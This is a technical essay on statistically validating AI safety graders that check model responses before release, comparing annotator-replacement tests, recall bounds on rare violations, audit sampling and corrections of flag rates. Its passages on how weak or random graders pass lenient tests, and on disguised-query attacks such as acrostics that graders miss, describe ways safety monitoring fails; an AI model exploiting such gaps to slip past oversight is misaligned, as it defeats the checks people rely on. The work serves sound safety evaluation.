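*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the grader with each rater in turn. It leaves out one rater and calculates, for each response, the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the grader and the share who gave the same label as the omitted rater. For numerical ratings, it uses the distance from the remaining raters' scores instead.

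Suppose A calls a response acceptable, while B, C and the grader call it a violation. With A left out, the grader matches both remaining raters and A matches neither, so the grader wins. With B left out, the grader and B each match one of the two remaining raters, so they tie, and the tie counts in favour of both.

Suppose that over 100 responses the grader does better than A on 10, A does better on 15, and they tie on 75. The grader does at least as well as A on 85% of responses, and A does at least as well as the grader on 90%, so the grader trails by 5 points. The standard error of that gap is also 5 points. If the margin is 15 points, the gap is two standard errors inside it, and the p-value is about 0.024. If the results against B and C are the same, the grader beats all three raters.

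The grader passes if it beats at least half of the raters, so two out of three. A correction for running several tests at once makes this harder. If the grader had a p-value of 0.024 against each of raters A and B but clearly lost to C, neither win would count, because the correction would then require p-values below about 0.018.

Calderon and colleagues recommend a margin of 20 points if the raters are experts, 15 if they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 10 if they are crowd workers. The grader in the example would pass with a margin of 20 or 15 points and fail with 10. They set the largest margin for experts because experts cost more, so replacing them saves more. A release gate needs the opposite, because subjects such as biological weapons require expert raters, and the grader would get the largest margin where mistakes are most dangerous. Calderon and colleagues do accept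 other margins if researchers can justify them, including by how serious mistakes would be, and suggest requiring more wins when the stakes are high.

The recommended minimum is three raters, because two provide no consensus to compare the grader with. If two raters disagree, the test can only show which of them the grader resembles more, and the result depends heavily on their personal biases. The recommended number of items is 50 to 100, and the t-test needs at least 30 to be valid. With a margin of 10 points, graders typically needed 100 to 150 items.

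On nine of their ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompting method, but a model can pass on a whole dataset and still fail on parts of it. In one dataset, experts answered ten questions about the emotional support that chatbots and people had offered to queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall. When the team tested each question separately, all six models did well on sensitivity, but all six failed on four of the ten questions. The models tended to struggle on questions that required emotional intelligence or understanding context.

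### When nearly every response is acceptable

When violations are rare, counting ties for both sides can let a program pass without detecting any of them. Suppose 100 responses include four violations, and three raters label every response correctly. A program that never flags anything loses to each rater on four responses and ties on 96. It trails each rater by only 4 percentage points, well within even the smallest recommended margin, and passes with a p-value of about 0.002.

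Calderon and colleagues found a case of this in expert ratings of the factual consistency of summaries. The experts used a scale from 1 to 5, and 89% of the majority ratings were 5. Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave mostly 5s, passed the test for factual consistency, while stronger models that used the scale more evenly did not. Calderon and colleagues note that a grader that always answered 5 would pass too.

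Their remedy is to weight each response by how rare its label is, so that violations and acceptable responses count equally as groups. The program that never flags anything would then trail by 50 points and fail. But the test would also depend almost entirely on the violations. By the paper's formula, the 100 responses, four of them violations, provide only as much information as about 15 equally weighted ones, which is half the minimum for the t-test.

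The weighted test also makes the margin more generous than it looks. If the raters were perfect, a grader that raised no false alarms could miss nearly 40% of violations and still trail them by less than 20 points. A developer who uses this test should therefore work out what share of violations a margin would let the grader miss before choosing it.

### Swapping one rating in three

The Alternative Annotator Test needs raters who have each rated many of the same responses. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), which proposes a method for guiding how language models reason, used 288 raters, but each rated only ten pairs of texts. That was far too few to test the grader against any one rater, so the team had to use an average across all raters, which does not give a pass or a fail.

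*ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) offers a version of the test for ratings from a changing pool of people. It needs at least three ratings per response but no record of who gave them.

1. Resample the responses in the validation set, as in bootstrapping.
2. Draw three human ratings for each response.
3. Copy each set of three, and replace one rating in the copy, chosen at random, with the grader's.
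4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the chance-corrected agreement coefficient, for the human sets and for the mixed sets.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin. By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus the human alpha.

A computer repeats this several hundred times, and the grader passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the rounds.

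Suppose that in one round of 100 responses, three people agree on 80 and split two to one on the other 20, and that 30% of all their labels are "violation". Two of the three possible pairs of raters disagree on each split response, so 13.3% of all pairs disagree. About 42% would disagree by chance. The human alpha is therefore 1 − 0.133/0.42, or 0.68. The disagreement is 1 − 0.68, or 0.32, and the margin is a tenth of that, or 0.032, so the mixed alpha must be above 0.65.

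The mixed alpha includes the grader's ratings. If the overall share of violations stays the same, 21 split responses give a mixed alpha of 0.67, which is high enough, and 24 give 0.62, which is too low. The cutoff is 22 splits, 10% more than the human raters had among themselves.

One of the three pairs in each mixed set still consists of two people, so for total disagreement to rise by 10%, the grader has to disagree with people 15% more often than they disagree with one another. In this example, two people differ on 13.3% of responses, and the grader could differ from a typical person on up to 15.3%.

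Because alpha corrects for chance, this test is much better at catching a grader that misses violations. With four violations in 100 responses and perfect raters, the program that never flags anything would reduce alpha from 1 to 0.49 and fail the test.

### The Statistical Turing Test

He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, propose an equivalence test called the Statistical Turing Test. For each rater in turn, they replace all of that rater's ratings with the grader's and recalculate alpha. They then compare the average of these alphas with the original alpha. The equivalence margin is a chosen fraction of the gap in alpha between two separate groups of people rating the same items. The test needs at least 80 items and four raters.

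GPT-4o mini passed when it rated films, where alpha was 0.199 with and without it. It failed when it rated the truthfulness of political statements, although alpha was again almost unchanged, at 0.100 with the model and 0.098 without it. It probably failed because of the margin, which averaged 0.034 but varied by about 0.030 between repetitions. Even random labels reduced alpha only to 0.090 on the statements, because people barely agreed with each other and the group had 43 members. The formula also treats the number of computer resamples as the sample size, so a developer could lower the p-value by running more resamples without collecting any new ratings.

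Omar and colleagues tried an equivalence version of their test in simulations. It passed only 3% of graders that were more accurate than people, while the non-inferiority version passed 98%. An equivalence test should behave this way, but that makes it unsuitable for choosing a safety grader.

### How often graders pass

Each simulated item had a known correct label, so Omar and colleagues could check whether AltRA-Test passed the right graders. Graders more accurate than the simulated people passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Less accurate graders passed about 1% of the time.

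These figures are for four possible labels. With only two, such as "violation" and "acceptable", the pass rate for better graders was 82% with 200 items and lower with 100. The general recommendation of at least 100 items is therefore too low for many safety checks, even before accounting for how rare violations are.

The team also tested 18 models on 20 real datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, which had the model reason before answering, 71 of 201 combinations of grader and dataset passed. When each grader used the best of up to five prompting methods, 95 passed. Results depended mostly on the dataset. Every grader passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, but none passed on the severity of hate speech, even though people agreed on it fairly well (alpha of 0.53).

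The team calculated the average number of items each model needed, and the median across models was 111. This figure covers only cases where the grader passed with the full 300 items, so it is the number of items a good grader needs to pass. Deciding whether an unknown grader is good could take more items.

One dataset had correct answers against which the test could be checked. People sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with an average accuracy of 94%. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when most raters are right, although safety ratings are seldom so clear-cut.

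Trying many graders and prompts also makes a lucky pass more likely. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated grading of students' answers, ran the Alternative Annotator Test on 5,787 combinations of model, prompt and grading criterion, an average of 56 per criterion. About 42% passed, and 90 of the 103 criteria had at least one pass. If every grader were useless and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one of 56 would pass 94% of the time. A 42% pass rate is far too high to be mostly luck, but a developer who tries dozens of prompts should still choose one and then test it on fresh responses.

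Researchers already rely on these tests to approve graders. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in German law, uses the Alternative Annotator Test as its main criterion for whether a grader can replace a human reviewer. Its human evaluation covers 45 solutions, slightly fewer than Calderon and colleagues recommend.

### A safety dataset with little agreement

DICES-350, the set of 350 chatbot conversations with more than 100 safety ratings each, is the closest of the 20 datasets to a release check. Agreement among its human raters was only 0.20. With the default prompt, replacing one rating in three with one from a proprietary Google or OpenAI model lowered agreement to between 0.06 and 0.16.

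The margin here was 10% of 0.80, or 0.08, so a grader could lower alpha from 0.20 to 0.12, a loss of 40% of the agreement among people, and still pass. If human agreement were 0.90, the margin would be 0.01, about 1% of the agreement. The test is therefore most lenient where people agree least, which in the psychiatrists' ratings was on suicide and self-harm.

Human agreement may also be lower than it should be. Omar and colleagues used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom the creators of DICES had removed for poor work. Careless raters lower alpha, which widens the margin.

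Four of the 11 graders passed with their best prompts. The three tests gave quite different results on this dataset, as the last row of the table shows.

| | Alternative Annotator Test | AltRA-Test | Statistical Turing Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grader replaces | Each rater in turn | One random rating per response | All of one rater's ratings, in turn |
| Type of test | Non-inferiority | Non-inferiority | Equivalence |
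| Margin | 10, 15 or 20 points, by type of rater | 10% of human disagreement | A fraction of the gap between two human groups |
| Raters per response | At least 3 | At least 3 | At least 4 |
| Recommended items | 50 to 100 | At least 100 | At least 80 |
| Graders that passed on DICES-350 | 9 of 11 | 4 of 11 | 2 of 11 |

Nobody knows the correct labels for these conversations, so the comparison cannot show which test is right. But a developer could pass most of these graders by choosing the most lenient test, so it should specify the test and the margin before seeing any results.

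Omar and colleagues also ran AltRA-Test separately within 13 groups of raters, defined by age, education, gender and race. Only Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model, passed in every group. The other three graders that had passed with the whole pool failed among Latinx raters, and one of them also failed in two other groups. They failed narrowly, and running 13 tests makes it more likely that a grader will fail at least one by chance, so this is weak evidence of a real problem with any one group. It does show that a grader can pass with the whole pool but fail within a group.

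### When a random grader passes

When people barely agree, a grader that assigns labels at random can be as good as one more person. In AltRA-Test, a random grader reduces alpha by about two-thirds because only one of every three pairs, the one between two people, is still informative. When human agreement is 0.20, alpha falls by 0.13, which exceeds the margin of 0.08, so the grader fails. When human agreement is 0.12, alpha falls by 0.08 and the margin is 0.088, so the grader passes if the validation set is large enough to show that the loss is within the margin.

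In the simulations, which used 200 items, sampling error kept random graders from passing when human agreement was above 0.1. They passed in 6% to 12% of runs when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

That floor excludes random graders, but it is a low standard for a release gate. If 0.2 is the reliability of a single rater, a panel of three has a reliability of 0.43, so more than half the variation in its average rating is noise. Several groups in DICES-350 were also below the floor, with agreement as low as 0.14, which is another reason to treat the results by group with caution.

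Weak raters can also help a grader pass the Alternative Annotator Test. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could choose poor raters to make a grader look good. They ask researchers to report how well the raters agreed and, if agreement is low, to use more items and a margin of no more than 10 points.

### Mistakes that people and graders share

Both non-inferiority tests use people's ratings as the only standard, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that theirs cannot detect errors that people and the grader share. They simulated people and graders who tended to choose the same wrong label, and less accurate graders still passed only 2% of the time. But the simulated mistakes fell on different items at random, which is less serious than a blind spot that makes everyone get the same items wrong.

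The tests can penalise a grader for catching errors that the panel missed. In the earlier round of 100 responses, people split on 20, and the grader needed fewer than 22 splits to pass. If the grader behaved like a typical rater but also correctly flagged five wrong drug doses that everyone on the panel missed, the number of splits would rise to 25, alpha would fall to 0.62, and the grader would fail. Before rejecting a grader, a developer should therefore have specialists review the responses that it flagged and the panel passed.

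### One rater or the whole panel

Both non-inferiority tests compare the grader with one person at a time. In a release check, however, the grader usually rates thousands of responses alone, where a developer with unlimited money would have used a panel. If the grader and each rater mislabel 10% of responses, the grader would pass, but the majority vote of three such raters would be wrong on only 2.8% if their errors are independent. Among 10,000 responses with 100 violations, the grader would falsely flag about 990, and the panel about 277.

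*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) defines the "rater equivalence" of a classifier as the smallest number of people whose combined judgement matches its performance. A grader with a rater equivalence of one might be good enough to fill a gap in a panel, but a grader that replaces a panel of three should have a rater equivalence of at least three.

A grader can also match a typical rater overall but miss the most severe violations. Suppose 1,000 responses contain 40 violations, five of them severe. Each rater catches all five severe violations and 70% of the others, and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. The grader misses all five severe violations, but catches 80% of the others and wrongly flags only 1% of acceptable responses. Krippendorff's alpha is about 0.435 with or without the grader, well above the floor, and the margin is 0.056. With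 enough responses in these proportions, the grader would pass AltRA-Test.

When the labels are "violation" and "acceptable", the test gives every disagreement the same weight, so the grader's better performance on ordinary responses makes up for the severe violations it misses. A developer would find the problem only by counting the misses among severe violations separately. A random sample of 100 of these responses would contain no severe violations about 60% of the time.

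## How many violations the check must contain

A grader's recall can be measured only on the violations in a validation set. If 4% of a model's responses are violations, 100 random responses contain about four. A grader that misses half of all violations would still catch all four one time in 16. At 95% confidence, catching all four is consistent with any miss rate up to 53%.

General minimum sample sizes, including the 100 items recommended for AltRA-Test, don't help much. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents software that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 human labels. Fifteen is a reasonable minimum for an average score, but with a 4% violation rate, 15 random responses would contain no violations 54% of the time.

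Even a few hundred carefully labelled responses can contain too few failures to validate a grader. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, people rated 360 safety cases with 99.72% agreement and found 13 failures. If a grader caught all 13, its true miss rate could still be as high as 21%.

### The zero-failure bound

If a grader misses a share q of violations, and its misses are independent, the chance that it catches all n violations in the set is (1 − q)^n. This chance is below 5% when q is above 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound. The bound is 53% for four violations, 14% for 20 and just under 5% for 59.

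The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n. The approximation is close for 20 violations (15%) but not for four (75%).

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to the model being tested. If a model gives no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, its harm rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 0.57%. For a grader's recall, n is the number of violations instead of the number of prompts, so a set large enough to bound a model's harm rate can be far too small to bound a grader's recall.

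A grader can miss one or two violations and still pass if the set contains more violations. The table gives the number needed to show a minimum recall with 95% confidence.

| Violations missed | Recall of at least 80% | Recall of at least 90% | Recall of at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 |

Allowing two misses mainly makes the check fairer to good graders, rather than lowering the standard. A grader with a true recall of 99% would catch all 59 violations only 55% of the time, but would miss no more than two of 124 about 87% of the time.

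The developer has to choose a row before starting, because adding violations after a miss gives a weak grader more chances to pass. Suppose the developer starts with 59 violations and, whenever the grader misses one, adds enough to reach the next row, stopping at 124. A grader whose recall is only 95% then has about a 9% chance of passing, up from just under 5%.

Finding 59 violations takes, on average, about 1,475 random responses at a violation rate of 4% and 11,800 at a rate of 0.5%. With three raters per response, that means 4,425 or 35,400 ratings, and the larger number would take 1,180 hours at two minutes per rating. At the 4% rate, about half of random samples of 1,475 would contain fewer than 59 violations. To have a 95% chance of finding 59, the developer should plan for about 1,800 responses, and more if some of the violations turn out to be errors by the panel.

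### Studies that count the two errors separately

In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety graders on responses to risky Chinese-language queries. Four chatbots first answered 538 plain queries each. Their unsafe rates ranged from 0.93% to 3.35%, which works out to only 39 violations in 2,152 responses. Disguising the queries in 21 ways, such as role-play and encoded text, produced another 7,040 violations. Language models supplied most of the reference labels, and three experts checked samples.

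On the disguised queries, six of the seven graders had an accuracy of 80% to 84%. Two of them, WildGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, scored 82.1% and 82.7%, but WildGuard caught 23% of violations while YuFeng-XGuard caught 64%. Their accuracy was similar because WildGuard wrongly flagged only 3% of safe responses, compared with 12% for YuFeng-XGuard.

Three smaller studies compared a grader with human labels and published enough detail to separate the errors. *SARSteer* (2025) proposes a way to improve the safety of models that process audio. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests AI agents with and without memory of earlier tasks, using the same grader for both. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) examines whether models become less safe when the tense or language of a request changes. The last column of the table is calculated from the counts, assuming the responses are independent.

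| | Violations caught | Safe responses wrongly flagged | Lowest recall consistent with the count (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 183 of 186 (98%) | 43 of 314 (14%) | 96% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 79 of 83 (95%) | 35 of 772 (5%) | 89% |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 175 of 177 (99%) | 112 of 678 (17%) | 96% |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | About 169 of 195 (87%) | About 10 of 75 (13%) | 82% |

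The figures in the last row differ from the paper's because the paper divides errors by all 270 responses. It reports a false negative rate of 9.6%, which is 26 misses out of 270, and describes this as missing one in ten violations. The reported precision of 94.4% implies that about 195 of the responses were unsafe, so the grader missed about 13% of violations. The reported false positive rate of 3.7% is also a share of all responses, and the grader wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones. *SARSteer* similarly reports a false negative rate of 3 in 500, although the grader missed 3 of 186 violations. The difference matters little for a grader this good, but when violations are rare, dividing by the whole set can make almost any grader look safe.

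The two rows for the agents show why one figure for a grader may not be enough. The grader's recall was high whether or not the agent had a memory, but the share of safe responses it wrongly flagged was more than three times as large when the agent had one.

### Adding violations on purpose

A developer can avoid reading thousands of acceptable responses by putting known violations into the validation set. For example, a set of 60 violations and 240 acceptable responses is enough to show a recall of 95% if the grader catches every violation. This works only if the grader catches the added violations about as often as it catches violations the new model produces.

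Invented violations may well be easier for a grader to catch than real ones. Someone asked to write a response that breaks a rule about drugs tends to break it openly and completely, whereas a model's real violation may be one wrong dose in an otherwise careful answer. Writers also tend to think of the harms listed in the safety standard, which the grader's instructions probably list too. The 26 violations that the grader missed in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* were subtle harms that the experts had noticed, and a set of blatant examples would have contained few like them. MagicSchool's revised graders caught every case in a synthetic set of the worst failures, but this is only mildly reassuring for the same reason.

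Attack prompts produce violations in the model's own words, but these can be unusual in other ways. Yang and colleagues, for example, disguised some queries as requests for acrostics, texts in which the first characters of the lines spell out a message. No grader caught more than 14% of the violations from this method, or more than 26% of those from a second acrostic method. Together the two methods supplied about a quarter of all the violations from disguised queries, which lowered every grader's overall recall. This matters less for a product whose users are unlikely to request harmful acrostics.

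Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts in these sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. As Kaur points out, this doesn't show that the prompts are unlike real attacks, because the real queries came mostly from ordinary use.

The new model's own violations are the best ones to add, if the developer can find them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some queries produced harmful outputs only after 10,000 or more attempts. It proposes steering the model to produce such outputs more often, then using the statistics of rare events to estimate how likely they are without steering. Steering could give a panel many more violations to label, though it may also change their wording. Because the method relies on an automated grader to recognise harm, it would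 miss any kind of violation that the grader misses.

The developer should report recall separately for natural, elicited and invented violations. A grader that catches all 50 invented violations and six of ten natural ones has a combined recall of 93%, but its recall on natural violations, which matters more, is only 60%.

### Reading what the grader passed

People often review only the responses that a grader flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of graders used in tests of attacks on chatbots, collected 6,642 human labels on responses that one grader had already flagged. People judged 1,437 of these responses (22%) harmful. The team left out unflagged responses because most were obvious refusals and labelling them would have used up the budget. That was reasonable for studying false alarms, but no number of such labels can show how many violations the first grader missed. The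 recall figures for the study's four other graders also cover only violations that the first grader caught.

To estimate recall, people have to read some of the unflagged responses too. Suppose a grader flags 300 of 10,000 responses, and reviewers confirm that 240 of these are violations. They then read a random 600 of the 9,700 unflagged responses and find three violations. This rate of 0.5% suggests that the grader missed about 48 violations in all. Its estimated recall is 240/(240 + 48), or 83%.

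The uncertainty in recall comes almost entirely from the three missed violations found in the sample of 600. The 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.5%, or from 10 to 141 missed violations in total, so recall could be anywhere from 63% to 96%. Confirming 240 violations did little to narrow this range.

Reading 900 responses at random would have worked about as well. They would have contained about 26 violations, and if the grader had caught 22 of them, the range would have been 65% to 96%. Auditing the unflagged responses saves effort mainly when the developer has to review every flag anyway, because then only the 600 unflagged responses add work. The audit also assumes little beyond correct human labels, because the sample is random.

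The audit must account for the share of responses the grader flags. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2026), three annotators read 76 responses a grader had called safe and 76 it had called unsafe. On average, they judged 1.3 of the "safe" responses unsafe and agreed with 67 of the "unsafe" labels. If the grader calls half of all responses unsafe, as in this sample, those rates imply a recall of 98%. If it calls only 1% unsafe, they imply a recall of 34%, because about 1.7% of the much larger "safe" group would still be unsafe.

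### Choosing which responses people read

Many graders give each response a score, and they often make mistakes on responses that score close to the cut-off. The developer can therefore have people read a larger share of those responses and weight the results to correct for it. If people read one in five responses near the cut-off and one in 20 elsewhere, each violation they find counts as five near the cut-off and as 20 elsewhere.

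*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a check of this kind at the Reserve Bank of Australia, where a model identified paragraphs about wages in notes from interviews with firms. Staff sampled 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. The error on the recall estimate was 0.014, compared with 0.034 for random sampling. Staff would have to sample about six times as many paragraphs at random to get an error of 0.014.

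*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) divides the items into groups, then uses scores to give likely errors a higher chance of selection within each group. For a model that misread about 1% of handwritten digits, 100 labels chosen this way estimated the error rate about as precisely as 900 random labels would have. On other data the gain was much smaller, and sampling by score without the groups was sometimes slightly worse than random sampling. For the method to work, the scores have to give some indication of where the errors are.

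A safety grader's worst misses may be violations that it gave very low scores. Suppose 8,700 of the 9,700 unflagged responses have very low scores, and people read 300 of these and find no violations. The zero-failure bound is 1%, so there could still be about 87 violations among the 8,700. Sampling mostly near the cut-off makes the estimate more precise if most misses are there, but the developer still needs to read many low-scoring responses to show that few misses are elsewhere.

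Other methods choose which items people label in order to measure agreement. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) first has several other language models score every item. It then draws 20 random subsets and keeps the one where the grader's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the whole set. People label only that subset. Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average error in estimating agreement with people by 18.7% compared with random selection, and it needed 32.5% fewer human labels.

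The method's drawback for a safety check is that Unell and colleagues estimate correlations and similar coefficients, and a subset can match the overall agreement while containing hardly any violations. If the other models miss the same harms as the grader, their outputs also won't show that people should read the responses containing those harms. The method is a good way to save money when choosing between graders, but it measures recall poorly.

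### More responses or more raters

With a budget of 3,000 ratings, a developer could have three people each rate the same 1,000 responses or one person rate 3,000. At a violation rate of 4%, the larger set contains 120 violations instead of 40.

Research on human evaluation mostly favours more items over more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated half as many. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026), which predicts how a panel will label emotions in conversations, found that spreading a fixed budget over more items was better at all 15 budget levels tested. A second extra label on the same item still helped, but less than half as much as the first.

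How many items and raters the check needs can depend on its purpose. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) compared ways to tell which of two models is closer to human judgements. Adding items helped most when the researchers counted how often each model was closer, but adding raters helped most when they measured the average size of the errors. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that accounting for each rater's habits across items increased both the budget and the number of raters needed. For one measure on the DICES safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100.

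When violations are rare, one rating per response is too few to measure recall, because rater errors create false violations. If each rater mislabels 10% of responses, a perfect grader would appear to have only 27% recall on the larger set.

A second review can give the developer most of the benefit of both options. Suppose one person rates each of 2,000 responses, including 80 violations, and a specialist reviews every response that the rater or the grader flags. The rater mislabels 10% of responses, and the grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable responses. If their errors are independent, the specialist reviews about 306 responses, of which 79 are violations. This check uses about 2,300 judgements, compared with 3,000 for 1,000 responses with three raters each, and contains almost twice as many violations.

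The specialist should also read a random sample of the responses that neither flagged. Both would miss only one of the 80 violations if their errors were independent, but they could miss many more if they tend to overlook the same kinds of violation.

Yang and colleagues used a similar approach for their reference labels. Three language models labelled every response, and experts inspected 20% of the responses on which all three agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split and 80% of those with three different labels. This focused expert review on the least certain labels. But if all three models made the same mistake, an expert had only a one-in-five chance of seeing it.

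Kim shows that a poor allocation can more than double the number of human reviews needed to estimate an average human rating. In one example, the grader predicts human ratings well for 500 items and poorly for another 500. Reviewing 33 items from the first group and 61 from the second, 94 in total, gives the required precision. Reviewing 150 and 45 also gives it, but takes 195 reviews. Reviewing the same share of each group is much less wasteful. In Kim's comparisons, the best allocation needed at most about 13% fewer reviews than that.

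### A separate count for each kind of violation

Testing a grader on 59 violations supports a claim about its recall only for that mix of violations. If 56 of them are mild and three are severe, and the grader catches them all, its miss rate for severe violations could still be 63%. The same applies to harm categories and languages, because a grader that is excellent at recognising insults in English can still be poor at recognising medical errors in Tamil. In *PresenceBench*, only three of the 13 failures came from Claude, so the set would also provide very little evidence of how well a grader catches Claude's failures.

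Checking each category separately takes many more violations. Ten categories with 59 violations each need 590, and if the overall violation rate is 1% and the categories are equally common, finding them takes about 59,000 random responses. A grader with a true recall of 99% in every category would also rarely pass a rule that allows no misses, because it would catch all 590 violations only about 0.3% of the time. If the rule allowed up to two misses among 124 violations in each category, the same grader would pass all ten about 25% of the time.

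Few developers can do this for every combination of severity, category and language. It makes sense to require the full count for the violations that would do the most damage, adding examples where there are too few. For the rest, the developer can publish the number of violations and misses in each group, so that readers can tell whether the grader caught two out of two violations or 60 out of 60.

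The violations counted must also be independent of one another. Suppose a developer writes ten versions of each of six harmful prompts and gets 60 violations, all of which the grader catches. If the 60 were independent, they would give an upper bound of about 5% on the miss rate. But if the grader catches one response about making a weapon, it will probably catch the responses to the other nine versions of that prompt. Counting each original prompt once leaves six violations, which give a bound of 39%.

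The truth is usually in between, and the design effect gives a rough estimate of where. With m versions of each prompt and a correlation of ρ between their results, the developer divides the number of responses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If ρ is 0.5, the 60 violations count as about 11 independent ones, and the bound is 24%. The developer has to take ρ from other data, because if the grader catches every violation, there are no misses to estimate it from.

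Large benchmarks have the same problem. Yang and colleagues collected 37,660 responses, but these all derive from 269 points in a safety policy, or 140 responses per point. Kaur gives an example from the Claude 2 model card. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, and four prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives a range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that lead to such a response, but the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A developer who checks a grader on repeated or reworded prompts should report both how many prompts led to violations and how many responses were violations.

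## From grader scores to a failure rate for the new version

Premise 4 in the argument for release is about the new version's true violation rate, which can be very different from the share of responses the grader flags (the flag rate). The developer therefore has to estimate the violation rate from the flags and work out how far off the estimate could be.

### Correcting the flag rate

If v is the violation rate, the expected flag rate is recall × v + (1 − specificity) × (1 − v). Solving for v gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

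violation rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1)/(recall + specificity − 1)

Suppose a grader with a recall of 0.80 flags 3% of the new version's responses. If its specificity is 0.98, the violation rate is 1.3%. If its specificity is 0.99, the rate is 2.5%, and if it never flags an acceptable response, the rate is 3.8%. The rate nearly triples as specificity goes from 0.98 to 1, a difference that a small validation set can easily miss.

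With a specificity of 0.96, the corrected rate would be −1.3%. A negative rate is impossible, so either chance has distorted one of the figures or the grader wrongly flags outputs less often on the new version than it did on the validation set. Rounding the result up to zero and reporting that the model never fails would be a mistake.

The correction also becomes unstable as the grader gets worse. Its denominator, recall + specificity − 1 (Youden's J), is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags responses at random. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) points out that the variance of the corrected rate grows with 1/J², so halving J roughly doubles the margin of error.

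### Uncertainty in recall and specificity

A margin of error based only on the number of responses the grader scored would be far too narrow, because recall and specificity are estimates too. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance for the corrected rate that includes all three sources of error:

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − v)² s(1 − s)/a + v² r(1 − r)/b] / (r + s − 1)²

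Here *f* is the flag rate among *n* responses, and *v* is the corrected violation rate. The developer measured specificity *s* on acceptable responses (*a* of them) and recall *r* on violations (*b* of them). Running the grader on more responses shrinks only the first term, so people must label more responses to shrink the other two.

In the opening example of a release gate, the developer measured the grader's recall as 70% on 20 violations and its specificity as 95% on 280 acceptable responses. The grader flagged 5.65% of 10,000 responses, and correcting that rate for the grader's errors gives an estimated violation rate of 1.0%. The 95% margin of error is about 4 percentage points, so the true rate could be between zero and about 5%, and the estimate can't show whether the new version meets a limit of 1%.

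About 96% of this variance comes from the specificity estimate and less than 1% from recall, although the developer measured recall on only 20 violations. Specificity matters more because it applies to the 99% of responses that are acceptable. A validation set designed to measure recall may therefore be poor for estimating the violation rate. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten violations and ten acceptable responses, then using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two. For the grader with a 3% flag rate, a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, the developer would label about seven acceptable responses for every violation under their rule.

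In simulations with 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels, the interval from Lee and colleagues contained the true rate about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. Their method also worked on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot responses, but the average intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That may be precise enough to tell a strong chatbot from a weak one, but checking a model against a safety limit of 1% requires far more precision.

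### Correcting the average instead

*Prediction-powered inference* avoids estimating recall and specificity. The developer averages the grader's scores on all the responses, has people rate a random subset, and adds the average human-minus-grader difference on that subset to the grader's average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) contrasts this method, which corrects only the average effect of the grader's mistakes, with the Rogan-Gladen correction, which models how the grader makes them.

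Suppose a grader flags 3.0% of 10,000 responses, and people rate a random 1,000 of them. In this subset, people find 21 violations (2.1%) and the grader flags 32 responses (3.2%). The human rate is 1.1 points lower than the grader's, so the estimated violation rate for all 10,000 responses is 3.0 − 1.1, or 1.9%. This estimate is right on average even if the grader is very inaccurate, because the random subset gives an unbiased estimate of the grader's average error.

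An estimate that is right on average can still be imprecise. If people and the grader flagged 16 of the same responses, the standard error of the estimate is 0.46 percentage points. The human ratings alone would give 0.45, so using the grader does not improve precision. A refined version called PPI++ addresses this by starting from the human average and adding only a weighted part of the difference between the grader's average on all responses and its average on the human-rated subset. In this example the best weight is about one half, which gives an estimate of 2.0% with a standard error of 0.37 points, about what 1,500 human ratings alone would give instead of the 1,000 used here.

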